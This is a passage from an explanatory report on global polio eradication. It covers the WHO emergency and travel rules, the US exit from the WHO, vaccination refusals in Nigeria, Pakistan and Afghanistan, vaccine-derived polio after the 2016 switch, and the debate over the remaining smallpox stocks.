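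Publicly naming countries is the closest thing the polio campaign has to a penalty, and how well it works depends on whether a government cares about its reputation. Pakistan's government seems to care, since the prime minister and health minister now take a direct part in the programme, though the thousands of Pakistani children paralysed by polio over the years were also a reason to get involved. Despite this strong national leadership, the Emergency Committee found in January 2026 that the quality of campaigns in the districts was uneven. Public criticism puts more pressure on ministers than on a local official who reports a vaccination that did not happen.

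In 2012 the Monitoring Board also recommended that no one leave a country with endemic polio without proof of vaccination. The WHO adopted a version of this about 18 months later.

### An emergency since 2014

On 5 May 2014 the WHO's Director-General declared the spread of polio a Public Health Emergency of International Concern, the highest level of alert that the International Health Regulations then allowed. The Director-General asked an Emergency Committee to reassess the situation every three months, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. After more than 12 years and 40 meetings, the emergency is still in effect.

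The committee sorts infected countries by the type of virus they have. Its strictest advice applies to those with wild virus or vaccine-derived types 1 or 3:

- The head of state or government should declare polio a national emergency.
- Everyone who lives there, and every visitor who stays longer than four weeks, should have a dose of vaccine between four weeks and 12 months before travelling abroad.
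- The country should give travellers a certificate, and should stop residents without one from leaving, by road, sea or air.

Countries with vaccine-derived type 2 poliovirus, the most common kind of outbreak, need only encourage travellers to be vaccinated. In the January 2026 lists, 11 countries were under the strict advice and 19 more countries and territories were under the milder advice. The strict group included Afghanistan, Pakistan and Germany, which was listed because of two sewage samples from Hamburg.

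The advice puts the burden on the country that might export the virus, which can vaccinate travellers before they leave. This costs that country money and somewhat inconveniences its citizens, giving the government a small reason to eliminate the virus. But the advice is not binding, and in January the committee noted that governments had not consistently followed its recommendation to declare a national emergency.

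The January meeting also exposed a weakness in the checking. Afghanistan sends its samples to a laboratory in Islamabad, and they stopped arriving when a dispute closed the land border in October 2025. The committee had a record of nine Afghan cases for 2025 and warned that the figure was incomplete. Memish and Ahmed later put it at 21, so more than half of the country's cases had been missing from the record for months. The correction raised the 2025 total for the two endemic countries from 40 to 52, still well below the 99 of 2024. But the improvement did not last in Afghanistan, which had 42 cases in 2026 by the time Memish and Ahmed wrote, while Pakistan had seven.

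At its next meeting, in May 2026, the committee unanimously kept the emergency in force. It again ruled out a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert that governments added to the regulations in 2024, according to EMPHNET's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic*. The committee also warned that a fall in cases and positive samples did not prove that vaccination was good enough to end transmission, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026).

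The process has become slow. The WHO did not announce the May decision until 25 August. Daily Pakistan dates the three-month extension of the advice from 21 August, and the previous extension began on 1 March. If both dates are right, the advice lapsed for nearly 12 weeks. But the Global Polio Eradication Initiative dates the new extension from May, which would leave no gap.

The committee met most recently on 30 September 2026, and the WHO published its statement on 13 November. TravelHealthPro's *Polio* (2026), a British travel advice page that still describes polio as an international emergency, lists 21 countries and territories whose status changed, including Australia, Ethiopia, Ghana, Israel and Madagascar. A change in status can mean that travel advice is added or withdrawn.

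The latest cases also make it very hard for the GPEI to meet its next target, which is certification by the end of 2027 that wild polio is gone. Children in Afghanistan were still becoming paralysed in the second half of 2026, so even if transmission had stopped immediately, the world would have had well under two years without the virus by that date. The commission could certify by then only if it accepted a much shorter wait than three years, and what happened in Borno is a reason not to do so.

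### The American exit from the WHO

The United States helped found the WHO in 1948 and was its largest donor. President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal in January 2025, mainly over the organisation's handling of COVID-19, and the government declared it complete a year later. The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* reports that American payments averaged $111 million a year in dues and about $570 million a year in voluntary contributions.

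The WHO says that the United States still owes it about $280 million, and Western News' *Expert insight* (2026) noted that WHO officials might not formally accept the US withdrawal while the debt stood. But the WHO cannot collect the money or keep a member that wants to leave. It has no power to penalize members, which is why countries could ignore its advice on smallpox and why its largest contributor can leave.

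American officials no longer take part in the WHO's committees, governing bodies or technical groups, so the United States has given up its vote in the World Health Assembly, which set both eradication goals. Newsmax's *Trump Officially Cuts Ties With WHO, Ending Decades-Long Partnership* (2026) reports, citing one unnamed source, that the United States recalled all its staff from WHO offices. Henderson was on assignment from the US government when he ran the smallpox campaign at the WHO.

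The break is less complete for polio than it looks, because the GPEI is a partnership that the CDC belongs to in its own right. Ghana's health authorities still named the CDC among their partners in October 2026, Pulse Ghana reported. Experts told The Independent in January that the exit could cripple the polio campaign, but since then the Emergency Committee has kept meeting and African laboratories have kept testing samples. A slow loss of expertise would be harder to see than a laboratory closing, though, and the CDC's international work has also had staff cuts.

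The American government says that it will work directly with other countries instead. This could pay for vaccination in a particular place, but it is a poor substitute for a single count or certificate, which is useful because every country accepts it. When the withdrawal took effect, American officials acknowledged that they had not worked out how to replace data from other countries that could give early warning of an outbreak.

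## Polio where authorities or communities refuse access

When Somalia held up the search for smallpox, its health minister wanted money, but the polio campaign has met refusals of another kind. Although its vaccine is free and its staff are trained, a Nigerian state government, militant commanders in Pakistan and the current rulers of Afghanistan have at various times kept vaccinators away from children, and some families have turned them away at the door. These refusals are a major reason wild poliovirus is still circulating 26 years after the campaign's original deadline.

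### How small a weak link can be

The group that keeps the virus circulating is often much smaller than a country. Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens (2017), in *Lessons From the Polio Endgame*, modelled how much vaccination such a group needs. They assumed a population with an R0 of 10, in which about 92 per cent of children must receive three doses of oral vaccine to stop wild poliovirus type 1. Most of the population had 95 per cent coverage. A smaller group within it had lower coverage, and the researchers varied the group's size and how much its members mixed with outsiders.

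A group with no outside contacts needs the full 92 per cent coverage. Contact with outsiders lowers the requirement, because most outsiders are immune and seldom pass the virus on, but it takes a great deal of mixing to make up for poor coverage. In one example, the group is a hundredth the size of the surrounding population and its members have 80 per cent of their contacts with one another. It still needs at least 63 per cent coverage. At 60 per cent the virus would survive there, although average coverage in the whole population would be almost 95 per cent.

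The model uses a hypothetical population and leaves out special vaccination campaigns, so 63 per cent is not a target for any real district. The general result matches what happened in Borno and along the border between Pakistan and Afghanistan, and it also applies to rich countries. In 1992 and 1993 polio struck 71 people in the Netherlands, nearly all from Protestant communities that reject vaccination on religious grounds, while the rest of the country was safe.

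Which countries are weak links also changes over time. Syria had high vaccination coverage and stopped polio before 2000, but the civil war disrupted its health services and the virus returned in 2013. Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens conclude that eradication campaigns should expect each country to immunise everyone living within its borders. That is reasonable to expect of a government that controls its territory, but Nigeria's government did not control all of Borno.

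### Kano, 2003–2004

In 2003, several states in northern Nigeria stopped vaccinating against polio after Muslim leaders claimed that the vaccine made girls infertile or contained HIV. One of the most prominent leaders, Datti Ahmed, was a physician. Most of the states soon resumed, but Kano, the most populous, refused for 11 months.

An earlier medical trial had made the claims easier to believe. During a meningitis epidemic in 1996, the American drug company Pfizer tested an antibiotic on children in Kano. Eleven of the 200 children in the trial died, and families sued the company, alleging that it had not obtained proper consent. Politics also played a part. Kano's new governor belonged to the opposition, and the vaccinators came from a federal government under a southern Christian president. They also had American funding in the year the United States invaded Iraq. Many parents wondered,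 too, why strangers kept bringing free drops for a disease they rarely saw when the local clinic had no malaria medicine.

Nigeria's wild polio cases rose from 355 in 2003 to 782 in 2004, and reached 1,122 in 2006. Travellers carried the virus from northern Nigeria to about 20 countries that had been free of polio, first in West and Central Africa and later as far as Yemen and Indonesia. In 2005 Yemen had nearly 480 cases and Indonesia about 300, together almost as many as Nigeria. By a widely quoted estimate, these outbreaks cost $500 million.

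The boycott was only one cause. Vaccination coverage in northern Nigeria was already poor, and the virus had started to reach neighbouring countries before Kano stopped vaccinating. Nigeria's worst year came two years after Kano resumed. Still, the boycott stopped vaccination in a large, crowded state where the virus was already spreading, and other countries suffered much of the harm.

Neither the WHO nor, in practice, Nigeria's president could order Kano to vaccinate. Kano's government sent out its own experts to have the vaccine tested, and Muslim leaders elsewhere vouched for it. In July 2004 the state resumed vaccination with doses made in Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country. This concession cost almost nothing. Kano wanted a supplier it trusted, which a larger grant would not have provided.

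The same suspicion persists in individual households. *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built* (Adepoju, 2026) describes the influential head of a household in Bauchi, a state next to Kano, who suspected that foreigners had made the vaccine to reduce the local population. The vaccination team asked a respected Islamic leader from a nearby community to visit him instead of arguing with him themselves. After several days of conversation, the man agreed to have his family vaccinated. This kind of persuasion is slow and depends on knowing whom the family trusts.

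### Pakistan and the CIA's vaccination drive

In early 2011 a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, ran a hepatitis B vaccination drive in the town of Abbottabad. The CIA had organised it to try to get DNA from the children in Osama bin Laden's compound and confirm that he was living there. American forces killed bin Laden that May, and *The Guardian* exposed the CIA's role in the drive in July. Militants, who had long accused vaccinators of spying for the United States, could now cite a real case.

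The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann measured the effect on vaccination by comparing children born before and after the disclosure, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. They expected the Taliban's anti-vaccine propaganda to carry more weight where that support was higher. For each standard deviation of extra support (roughly, the typical gap between a district and the average), vaccination rates fell by a further 12 to 20 per cent. The method cannot separate the effect of the news itself from the effect of the Taliban's use of it. It also leaves out any fall that all districts shared, so the total fall may have been greater.

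Polio cases in Pakistan fell from 198 in 2011 to 58 in 2012. In June 2012, Hafiz Gul Bahadur, a militant commander in North Waziristan, banned polio vaccination until the United States stopped its drone strikes. Another commander imposed a ban in South Waziristan, and vaccinators lost access to roughly a quarter of a million children. That December, gunmen killed nine polio workers in three days. Cases then rose to 93 in 2013 and 306 in 2014, more than half of them in the tribal areas along the Afghan border. The increase and the spread of Pakistani virus to other countries helped lead the WHO to declare an international emergency in May 2014.

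The bans probably account for more of those cases than the general loss of trust does, though the CIA's operation had given the commanders a better excuse. Gul Bahadur demanded a change in American military policy, which neither the GPEI nor Pakistan's health ministry could offer. His ban stopped having much effect when the Pakistani army attacked North Waziristan in June 2014. About a million people fled, and health workers vaccinated many of them at checkpoints as they left. Pakistan had 54 cases the next year. By then the White House had promised that the CIA would not use vaccination programmes as cover again. The United States was among the polio campaign's main donors, so the CIA had damaged a programme that its own government helped fund.

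Attacks on vaccination teams in Pakistan continue. IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026) lists several from the autumn of 2026. On 22 September, gunmen killed two police officers guarding a team of women vaccinators in Balochistan. In Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, which borders Afghanistan, armed men kidnapped four polio workers on 2 November, killed two more officers on 3 November and seized a campaign supervisor on 4 November. Pakistan's government supports the campaign at the highest level but cannot guarantee vaccinators' safety in every district.

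### Afghanistan's doors

The Taliban have changed their position several times. In 2018, while they were still fighting the Afghan government, they stopped house-to-house vaccination in areas they held. Commanders feared that vaccinators, who visited and marked every house, could guide air strikes. After taking power in August 2021, the Taliban let the visits resume. According to a newsletter item, *Update on Polio Eradication*, the campaign that began that November was to cover 3.3 million children in places vaccinators had been unable to reach.

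The Taliban then suspended the visits again in the autumn of 2024. ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026) dates the decision to October, and VOA's *Polio vaccination campaign begins in Afghanistan, as cases surge* (2026) to September. The Taliban still allowed vaccination, and in November 2026 they launched a national campaign for 12.8 million children under five, which the health minister urged religious scholars and tribal leaders to support. But vaccinators have had to wait at mosques and other fixed sites for parents to bring their children, and the Taliban did not say whether the new campaign would be different.

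Fixed sites miss the children the campaign most needs to reach. Memish and Ahmed met a father in Kandahar who had travelled an hour to have his four-year-old son vaccinated, losing time he could have spent earning. Many parents cannot do that. A former UNICEF officer told VOA that families cannot take their children to the mosques and that there are too few women vaccinators. A vaccination adviser in Kabul said that displaced, returning and nomadic families are the most likely to miss vaccination.

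Other causes may have contributed to the rise in cases. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghan officials blame the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. The Tribune's *Pakistan reports ninth polio case from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026) reports that Pakistani officials directly link the virus in three cases in Khyber district to strains in Afghanistan. Both can be right, because people cross the border in both directions. But Pakistan is unlikely to be the main source of the increase, since its cases were falling while Afghanistan's doubled.

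The timing of Afghan cases is also consistent with the suspension of house visits. Cases did not jump in 2025, the first full year without the visits, but a gap in immunity takes time to build up. If 12.8 million children are under five, about 2.5 million reach vaccination age each year. If fixed sites miss one in five of them, the number of unprotected children grows by 500,000 a year, and the virus has more people to infect in the second year than in the first.

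Barrett's model, which compares the price of vaccination with the harm of infection, is of limited help here. Donors pay for the vaccine, so the burden of house visits on the Taliban is mainly political, because they would have to let outsiders, many of them women, go to every door. The harm of infection may look small to the Taliban. Fifty paralytic cases imply roughly 10,000 infections, nearly all without symptoms, and other causes of child death are much more common in Afghanistan. The WHO has little to bargain with. KabulNow (2026) reports that the WHO has urged the Taliban to make the most of fixed sites and to "explore feasible house-to-house strategies".

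### The count in 2026

Afghanistan's polio cases for 2026 rose from 42 in late October to 50 by early November, according to Pakistani sources cited by The Tribune. Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026) reports that Pakistan's cases rose from 7 to 12 by 4 December.

| Year | Afghanistan | Pakistan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
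| 2024 | 25 | 74 | 99 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 | 52 |
| 2026 | 50 (to early November) | 12 (to 4 December) | at least 62 |

Pakistan has made progress against polio, but ten of its 12 cases were in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, eight of them in the districts of Bannu and Khyber. In Bannu, security restrictions have kept vaccinators from some children. Memish and Ahmed report that good campaigns have helped suppress the virus around Peshawar and Quetta, so vaccination campaigns still work where teams can carry them out.

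Sewage tests showed less progress in 2025 than case counts did. A WHO bulletin from March 2026 lists 651 positive samples in Pakistan for 2025, including late results, compared with 628 for 2024. Paralytic cases fell by more than half over the same period. Pakistan may have tested more sewage, or vaccination may have protected more children from paralysis without stopping them from spreading the virus.

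The virus also travels well beyond the region. In 2025, an Afghan strain turned up in Hamburg's sewage. Even in a rich country, such a virus could spread through an unvaccinated community like the one in the Netherlands.

### How India reached the children it was missing

India had 741 cases of wild polio in 2009, nearly half of the world's total. It had 42 in 2010 and one in 2011, a girl in West Bengal who fell ill that January. No one has caught wild polio in India since, and the WHO certified its South-East Asia region polio-free in March 2014.

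In India, polio survived longest in two poor northern states, Uttar Pradesh and Bihar. In western Uttar Pradesh many Muslim families refused the drops, often because they had heard that the vaccine caused infertility. The rumour may have drawn on memories of the coercive sterilisation campaign of the 1970s. Vaccinators marked each house to show whether they had reached every child, and others went back for the children they had missed. UNICEF recruited several thousand local people, mostly women, to visit reluctant families, and imams and doctors from Muslim universities endorsed the vaccine. Teams also vaccinated children on trains and at bus stations, and looked for migrant families at brick kilns and building sites.

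The standard oral vaccine also worked less well in parts of India. In 2006 researchers estimated that one dose protected only about 9 per cent of children in Uttar Pradesh against type 1, compared with 21 per cent in the rest of the country, probably because of crowding and diarrhoea. At those rates, ten doses would protect 61 per cent of children in Uttar Pradesh and 91 per cent elsewhere. India therefore vaccinated the same children almost monthly in the worst areas, and in 2010 it introduced a more effective vaccine against types 1 and 3.

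The two-type vaccine's contribution is disputed. Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens argue that the main obstacle to eradication was consistently failure to vaccinate, not failure of the vaccine. They point out that earlier single-type vaccines left children vulnerable to the other types. Most of India's cases in 2009 were indeed type 3. But by then repeated vaccination rounds had reached nearly every child in Uttar Pradesh, and cases fell sharply soon after the two-type vaccine was introduced, so the better vaccine probably mattered a good deal in India.

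India's success is a good guide to Bauchi or Peshawar, where the state wants vaccination and some parents do not, but a poorer one to Kandahar. Indian officials could send teams, funded largely from India's own budget, back to the same street every month, and no armed group or government blocked them. Local women persuaded many families by visiting them at home, and the Taliban have suspended such visits.

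### Should eradication give way to control?

Two people who had helped end smallpox came to doubt that polio could be eradicated. In 2006 Isao Arita, who had succeeded Henderson as head of the smallpox campaign, and Frank Fenner wrote with a colleague in *Science* that the world should aim for effective control instead. Countries would vaccinate indefinitely through their ordinary health services, respond to outbreaks, and accept that some cases would continue.

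Those who favour control say that the campaign has taken resources from other health work. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed interviews from seven countries and the campaign's global partners, and found that it had improved laboratories and the search for neglected families, but had also drawn attention away from routine services and distorted health workers' pay. In the 1990s critics had already asked whether poor countries should spend money on polio if it was a low priority for them. Rodriguez and colleagues do not recommend abandoning eradication, but they advise caution about starting more such campaigns.

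Supporters of eradication reply that case numbers will not stay low without the effort that reduced them. Thompson's 2007 estimate of 200,000 paralytic cases a year under routine vaccination alone may be too high now, but her expectation of a large rebound is understandable. Between 2000 and 2018, coverage with the third dose of oral vaccine ranged from 24 to 73 per cent in Afghanistan and from 31 to 57 per cent in Nigeria. Ordinary health services would have to reach most children before they could control polio. Nigeria, which lacked such services, eliminated wild polio through repeated vaccination campaigns.

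If supporters are right that eradication is within reach, restoring house visits in southern Afghanistan and access to Bannu should cut cases to almost nothing within two or three years, as happened in India. Critics expect access to be repeatedly gained and lost, with cases rising each time it is lost. So far the record fits the critics' view better. Since 2016 the combined yearly total of cases in Afghanistan and Pakistan has ranged from 5 to 176, with no clear downward trend. It was 5 in 2021, when supporters could reasonably believe that the end was near, but 99 in 2024.

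That record is a strong argument against trusting the next target date, but a weaker one for switching from eradication to control. Under control, vaccinators would still have to reach the children of Kandahar and Bannu, or other countries would face a permanent source of virus. Control would save money mainly by allowing fewer campaigns and less surveillance in polio-free countries, and Nigerian virus reinfected such countries after 2003. Barrett and Hoel's finding that a high vaccination rate should never continue indefinitely assumes that eradication is feasible. If the Taliban keep refusing access for another decade, that assumption fails, and spending heavily every year to hold polio down may be the least bad choice left.

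The 30 per cent budget cut of 2026 has already moved the campaign some way from eradication towards control, since it falls hardest on work outside Afghanistan and Pakistan. No health assembly voted for that change. The cut leaves countries with weak health services less protected while the virus is spreading faster in Afghanistan. The same combination made the years after Kano's boycott so expensive.

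## What can go wrong after a disease is gone

If vaccinators one day reach every child in Kandahar and Bannu and wild polio dies out, governments will have to decide whether to stop vaccinating. Barrett's dividend depends on their stopping, but each year after they do, more children grow up without immunity, and a returning virus could do more harm. *Towards the endgame and beyond* (Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues, 2013) describes a milder version of this problem in diseases that have become rare but not disappeared. After a mass campaign, few people fall ill for some years while the number of unprotected people grows, and then the infection can return in a huge outbreak, as measles did in Mongolia in 2001.

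Most countries had ended routine smallpox vaccination by the early 1980s, so about two thirds of people alive today have never had the vaccine. Suppose, optimistically, that the remaining third are all still immune. If R0 is 5, one case would then infect (1 − 1/3) × 5, or about 3.3, other people.

During a campaign, a country can protect itself by vaccinating its own people. Once it stops vaccinating, its safety depends on every other government and every laboratory that still has the virus. Eradication therefore creates a second participation problem, and countries may fail to take part for different reasons than they did during the campaign.

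### How the polio vaccine can cause polio

The oral vaccine contains live, weakened polioviruses that multiply in a child's gut. The campaign needed it because it stops children from catching the virus and passing it on. The injected vaccine contains killed virus and protects against paralysis but not against infection (Auzenbergs et al., 2025, *Vaccination strategies against wild poliomyelitis in polio free settings*).

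The weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine can regain its strength in two ways. Occasionally it changes within a few weeks inside one vaccinated child and paralyses that child or a close contact. This happened 200 to 400 times a year worldwide when countries used a vaccine against all three types of polio. The virus can also pass from child to child, changing a little each time, until it spreads and paralyses as the wild virus does. Epidemiologists call this changed virus a vaccine-derived poliovirus.

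In the article republished by NDTV, Wallace writes that the weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine can keep spreading where vaccination coverage is below about 80 per cent. The strains can also reach countries that no longer use that vaccine, such as the United States, where one paralysed an unvaccinated young man in New York in 2022.

The oral vaccine used to end wild polio can cause polio again in places that use it poorly. GPEI's *OPV Cessation* concludes that all routine use of the vaccine must end as soon as possible after wild transmission stops.

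### Why countries have to stop together

Barrett, in *Stop! The Polio Vaccination Cessation Game*, treats the end of vaccination as a separate game between countries. After eradication, each country can keep the oral vaccine, switch to the injected one, or stop vaccinating. Only stopping yields the dividend, and how safe it is depends on what other countries choose.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a country would save 1 unit a year by stopping vaccination, and that an outbreak among its unprotected children would cost it 50. Each other country that still uses the oral vaccine adds a 1 per cent chance a year that a vaccine-derived virus arrives and causes such an outbreak. If nine others still use it, a country that stops saves 1 unit a year but loses about 4.5 on average, so it should keep vaccinating. It would break even with two remaining users, and with none it would keep the full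 saving and face no risk from abroad.

Stopping oral polio vaccination is again a coordination game, with one equilibrium in which everyone vaccinates and another in which nobody does. Timing matters more than it did during eradication, because a country that stops using the oral vaccine before its neighbours leaves its newborns exposed to their vaccine viruses, whereas eliminating polio before them made it safer.

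A country that doesn't trust the others can use the injected vaccine, which protects its children from paralysis without endangering people abroad. But it has to keep paying for vaccination.

The example assumes that a country's own vaccine viruses disappear as soon as it stops using the vaccine. In practice, their persistence turned out to be decisive.

### The withdrawal of 2016

Nobody had found wild type 2 poliovirus since 1999, and the global commission certified its eradication in 2015. But the type 2 part of the oral vaccine was still paralysing children. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine and Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015) attributes more than 97 per cent of the 686 cases in vaccine-derived outbreaks since 2006 to that part of the vaccine.

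Every country that used the three-type polio vaccine was to replace it, within the same two weeks of April 2016, with one that contained only types 1 and 3. According to *Implementing the Synchronized Global Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Polio Vaccines*, this involved 155 countries and territories, which together used about two billion doses a year. The WHO's advisers wanted them all to switch at once to reduce the risk of new vaccine-derived outbreaks (Farrell, Hampton and colleagues, 2017, *Monitoring and Validation of the Global Replacement of tOPV with bOPV*). Health workers at several hundred thousand facilities had to give up their old stock for destruction. Countries were also to add at least one dose of injected vaccine, which covers type 2, to their routine schedules.

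Planners expected a few outbreaks to follow, three in the first year and fewer each year after that. They kept a reserve of 519 million doses of a vaccine against type 2 alone, down from the 750 million planned earlier.

Nearly all governments kept their promises, and GPEI's *Study shows "the switch" was a success* called the change the largest and fastest vaccine rollout in history. Eight years later, Molodecky and Sutter (2024), two outside experts commissioned by the GPEI, called the withdrawal a failure in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*. Since the withdrawal, vaccine-derived type 2 virus had infected or reinfected 53 countries and paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 of them, compared with 318 cases of paralysis in 15 countries in the six years and four months before it. The GPEI had spent over $1.8 billion fighting the outbreaks.

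The problem grew slowly. For two years only four countries had cases. Pakistan and Syria stopped their outbreaks quickly, but Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not.

| Year after the withdrawal | Type 2 vaccine-derived cases | Countries with cases | Doses used against the outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third (to April 2019) | 84 | 7 | about 110 million |
| Fourth (to April 2020) | 544 | 21 | about 110 million |
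| Fifth (to April 2021) | more than 1,000 | 24 | more than 400 million |

In the fourth year, cases rose more than sixfold, but the number of doses did not rise. Manufacturers had stopped making the type 2 vaccine in bulk because the plan was to keep the type 2 virus out of circulation, so the campaign was running short. It vaccinated smaller areas than it should have, and 42 per cent of that year's detections of the virus were in places the outbreak campaigns had left out.

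The live type 2 vaccine that health workers had to use to stop type 2 outbreaks could also start new ones. Wherever they missed too many children, the vaccine virus could begin to spread. In the eight years after the withdrawal, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 26 separate vaccine-derived strains, 22 of them from vaccine used inside the country. It stopped about 70 per cent of them, but new ones kept appearing. One strain that emerged in Nigeria in 2020 caused more than 760 cases in 15 countries.

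Leftover stock of the old vaccine was another danger. Most countries checked fewer than 30 per cent of their health facilities for leftover vials, and those that did check found substantial amounts. Molodecky and Sutter think Pakistan's 2019 outbreak, which lasted two years and caused more than 500 cases in Pakistan and Afghanistan, may have begun when somebody used the old vaccine by mistake. They found little sign that leftover vials started outbreaks elsewhere, so poor outbreak response explains far more of the total.

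Routine vaccination largely determined how much a country suffered. In Egypt, where it reaches more than 95 per cent of children, a vaccine-derived virus circulated in the sewage for about two years from 2020 and paralysed nobody. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, with coverage as low as 38 per cent, had more than 700 cases. Both had carried out the same withdrawal, but their ability to cope with the consequences was so unequal that universal participation was not enough.

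Comparing cases before and after the withdrawal does not by itself prove that it was a mistake, because the type 2 component would have continued to paralyse some of the children who received it. If it had paralysed as many as 200 a year, the withdrawal prevented 1,600 cases in eight years. Outbreaks caused 3,300 cases in that time, whereas the earlier rate of about 50 a year would have led to 400. On these figures, the withdrawal still seems to have caused about 1,300 more cases than it prevented, although outbreaks might have become more frequent anyway as preventive campaigns became rarer.

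The failure is also not a reason for countries to keep using the oral vaccine forever. Duintjer Tebbens, Pallansch and colleagues (2015), in *An economic analysis of poliovirus risk management policy options for 2013–2052*, simulated that policy and found that it led to continued high costs, many cases, or both. They also found that stopping would very probably lead to at least one outbreak, and they relied on an aggressive response to control it. The campaign carried out that response badly. The GPEI has acknowledged shortcomings and says that immunity in some places was lower than it had estimated.

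### A newer vaccine and the next withdrawal

Since March 2021 the campaign has used a redesigned oral vaccine against type 2, whose weakened virus is less likely to regain the ability to cause paralysis. Health workers had given over 1.2 billion doses in 42 countries by the time the GPEI replied to the evaluation, and the total has since passed two billion.

The new vaccine has reduced the problem without ending it. By May 2024 scientists had traced at least 15 new outbreak strains in ten countries to it, with 94 cases. That is roughly one strain for every 80 million doses, though the true rate is probably higher because some strains go undetected for months or years. Molodecky and Sutter also say the long wait for the new vaccine let the virus spread. Governments had heard that the old vaccine was risky and the new one would be much better, so many delayed their response to outbreaks until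 it arrived.

Cases have since fallen, by about 60 per cent between the 2020 peak and 2023 according to the GPEI. The Independent's *Malawi vaccinates a new generation of children against polio* reports 151 vaccine-derived cases in 13 countries from January to October 2025, about four times the 38 wild cases in the same months. The WHO (2026) credits the new vaccine, which seldom reverts, with helping to reduce transmission in several countries, and has approved a further version for purchase by UN agencies. Supply is no longer the main limit, according to GPEI's *27th meeting of the Global Commission for the Certification of Eradication* (2026), which cites shortages of money and the uneven quality of vaccination campaigns.

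Types 1 and 3 have yet to be withdrawn from the oral polio vaccine, and withdrawing them will be harder. Type 2 paralyses only about one in 2,000 of the people it infects, a tenth of the rate for type 1. If the next withdrawal led to as many infections as the last, some 33,000 children could be paralysed, compared with 3,300 after the type 2 withdrawal. Health workers would notice a type 1 outbreak sooner, which might keep it smaller.

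Molodecky and Sutter would allow the next withdrawal of oral vaccine only after the global commission has certified the end of wild polio and the campaign has stopped every persistent vaccine-derived outbreak. They want manufacturers to keep making the oral vaccine so that countries could reverse the decision. They also suggest replacing the single worldwide date with a staggered schedule, in which Europe, the Americas and the Western Pacific would stop first, and Africa and the Eastern Mediterranean last. This departs from the logic of stopping together, but the regions that would go first are best able to protect their children with the injected vaccine.

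They thought in 2024 that meeting these conditions would take at least five years of maximum effort. The targets in the WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) are slightly more hopeful, with an end to type 2 outbreaks by 2028.

Even then, governments would not get the savings at once. The WHO's advisers recommend giving every child at least two injected doses for at least ten years after oral vaccination ends. *Polio endgame risks and the possibility of restarting the use of oral poliovirus vaccine* notes that they did not consider the cost and predicts that some governments will reconsider. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a ten-year delay cuts the present value of the savings by about a quarter. During that time, vaccine makers would also keep large amounts of poliovirus, which they need for their work. In 2017 an accident at a Dutch vaccine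 plant infected a worker with wild type 2 virus, which had last appeared naturally 18 years earlier. He did not start an outbreak, but the Netherlands has communities that refuse vaccination.

### The last stocks of smallpox

In August 1978, ten months after Ali Maow Maalin fell ill in Somalia, Janet Parker caught smallpox in Birmingham, England. She was a medical photographer who worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory, and she died the next month. An inquiry concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory.

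In the mid-1970s about 75 laboratories told the WHO they held smallpox virus. The WHO asked them to destroy their samples or send them to one of a few approved centres. Most had little reason to keep them, and Parker's death made keeping them look reckless. South Africa destroyed its collection in December 1983, which left two known stocks, at the CDC in Atlanta and at an institute in Moscow. Russia moved its collection to a laboratory in Siberia in 1994.

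The WHO expected these to go as well, but the date has kept moving:

- 1990: The United States proposes that both countries destroy their stocks once scientists have recorded the virus's genetic code. WHO advisers aim for the end of 1993.
- 1996: The World Health Assembly sets a new date, June 1999.
- 1999: The Assembly allows the stocks to remain until 2002 at the latest, for research.
- 2002: It extends the research again and sets no date.
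- 2011: It reaffirms that the stocks should go, and puts off choosing a date for three years.
- 2014: Member states fail to agree on one.

Those who want to keep the virus say that scientists need it to test drugs, vaccines and diagnostic kits against the real virus. Regulators have since approved two drugs. Others want to destroy it because they say the essential research is finished and the stocks are the most likely source of another accident like the one in Birmingham. Many developing countries, which suffered most from smallpox, have pressed for the stocks to be destroyed.

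Neither of the two holders can be certain that the other would destroy all its samples, and a government that suspects a rival of secretly keeping some will want to keep its own to develop defences. If both could be sure, they might agree to destroy them. But a vial is far easier to hide than an epidemic, so governments would find it much harder to reassure each other than they did during the campaign.

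Honest governments can also be wrong about what virus stocks they hold. In July 2014 staff clearing a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials labelled as smallpox, probably from the 1950s, and tests showed that some of the virus could still grow. The United States had been reporting for 30 years that all its smallpox was in Atlanta.

In 2018 scientists reported making a related virus artificially, so destroying every sample of smallpox virus would no longer guarantee that the disease could never return. That weakens the case for destruction as a final safeguard, but not as a way to prevent accidents.

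The question was still open when the WHO's Executive Board discussed it in January 2024. According to notes by the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists that follows WHO meetings, the board noted the latest report and members asked for regular inspections of the two laboratories. As far as is publicly known, there was still no date for destruction in 2026. The American withdrawal from the WHO that January has made it less likely that one will be set. The United States holds one of the two stocks but no longer has a member's duty to report on it, and the Assembly has lost much of its influence there.

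### The Soviet weapons programme

The Soviet Union, which had proposed smallpox eradication and donated most of the vaccine, was also secretly working on smallpox as a weapon. It had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official texts. Its weapons programme grew in the years after it signed. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had broken the treaty.

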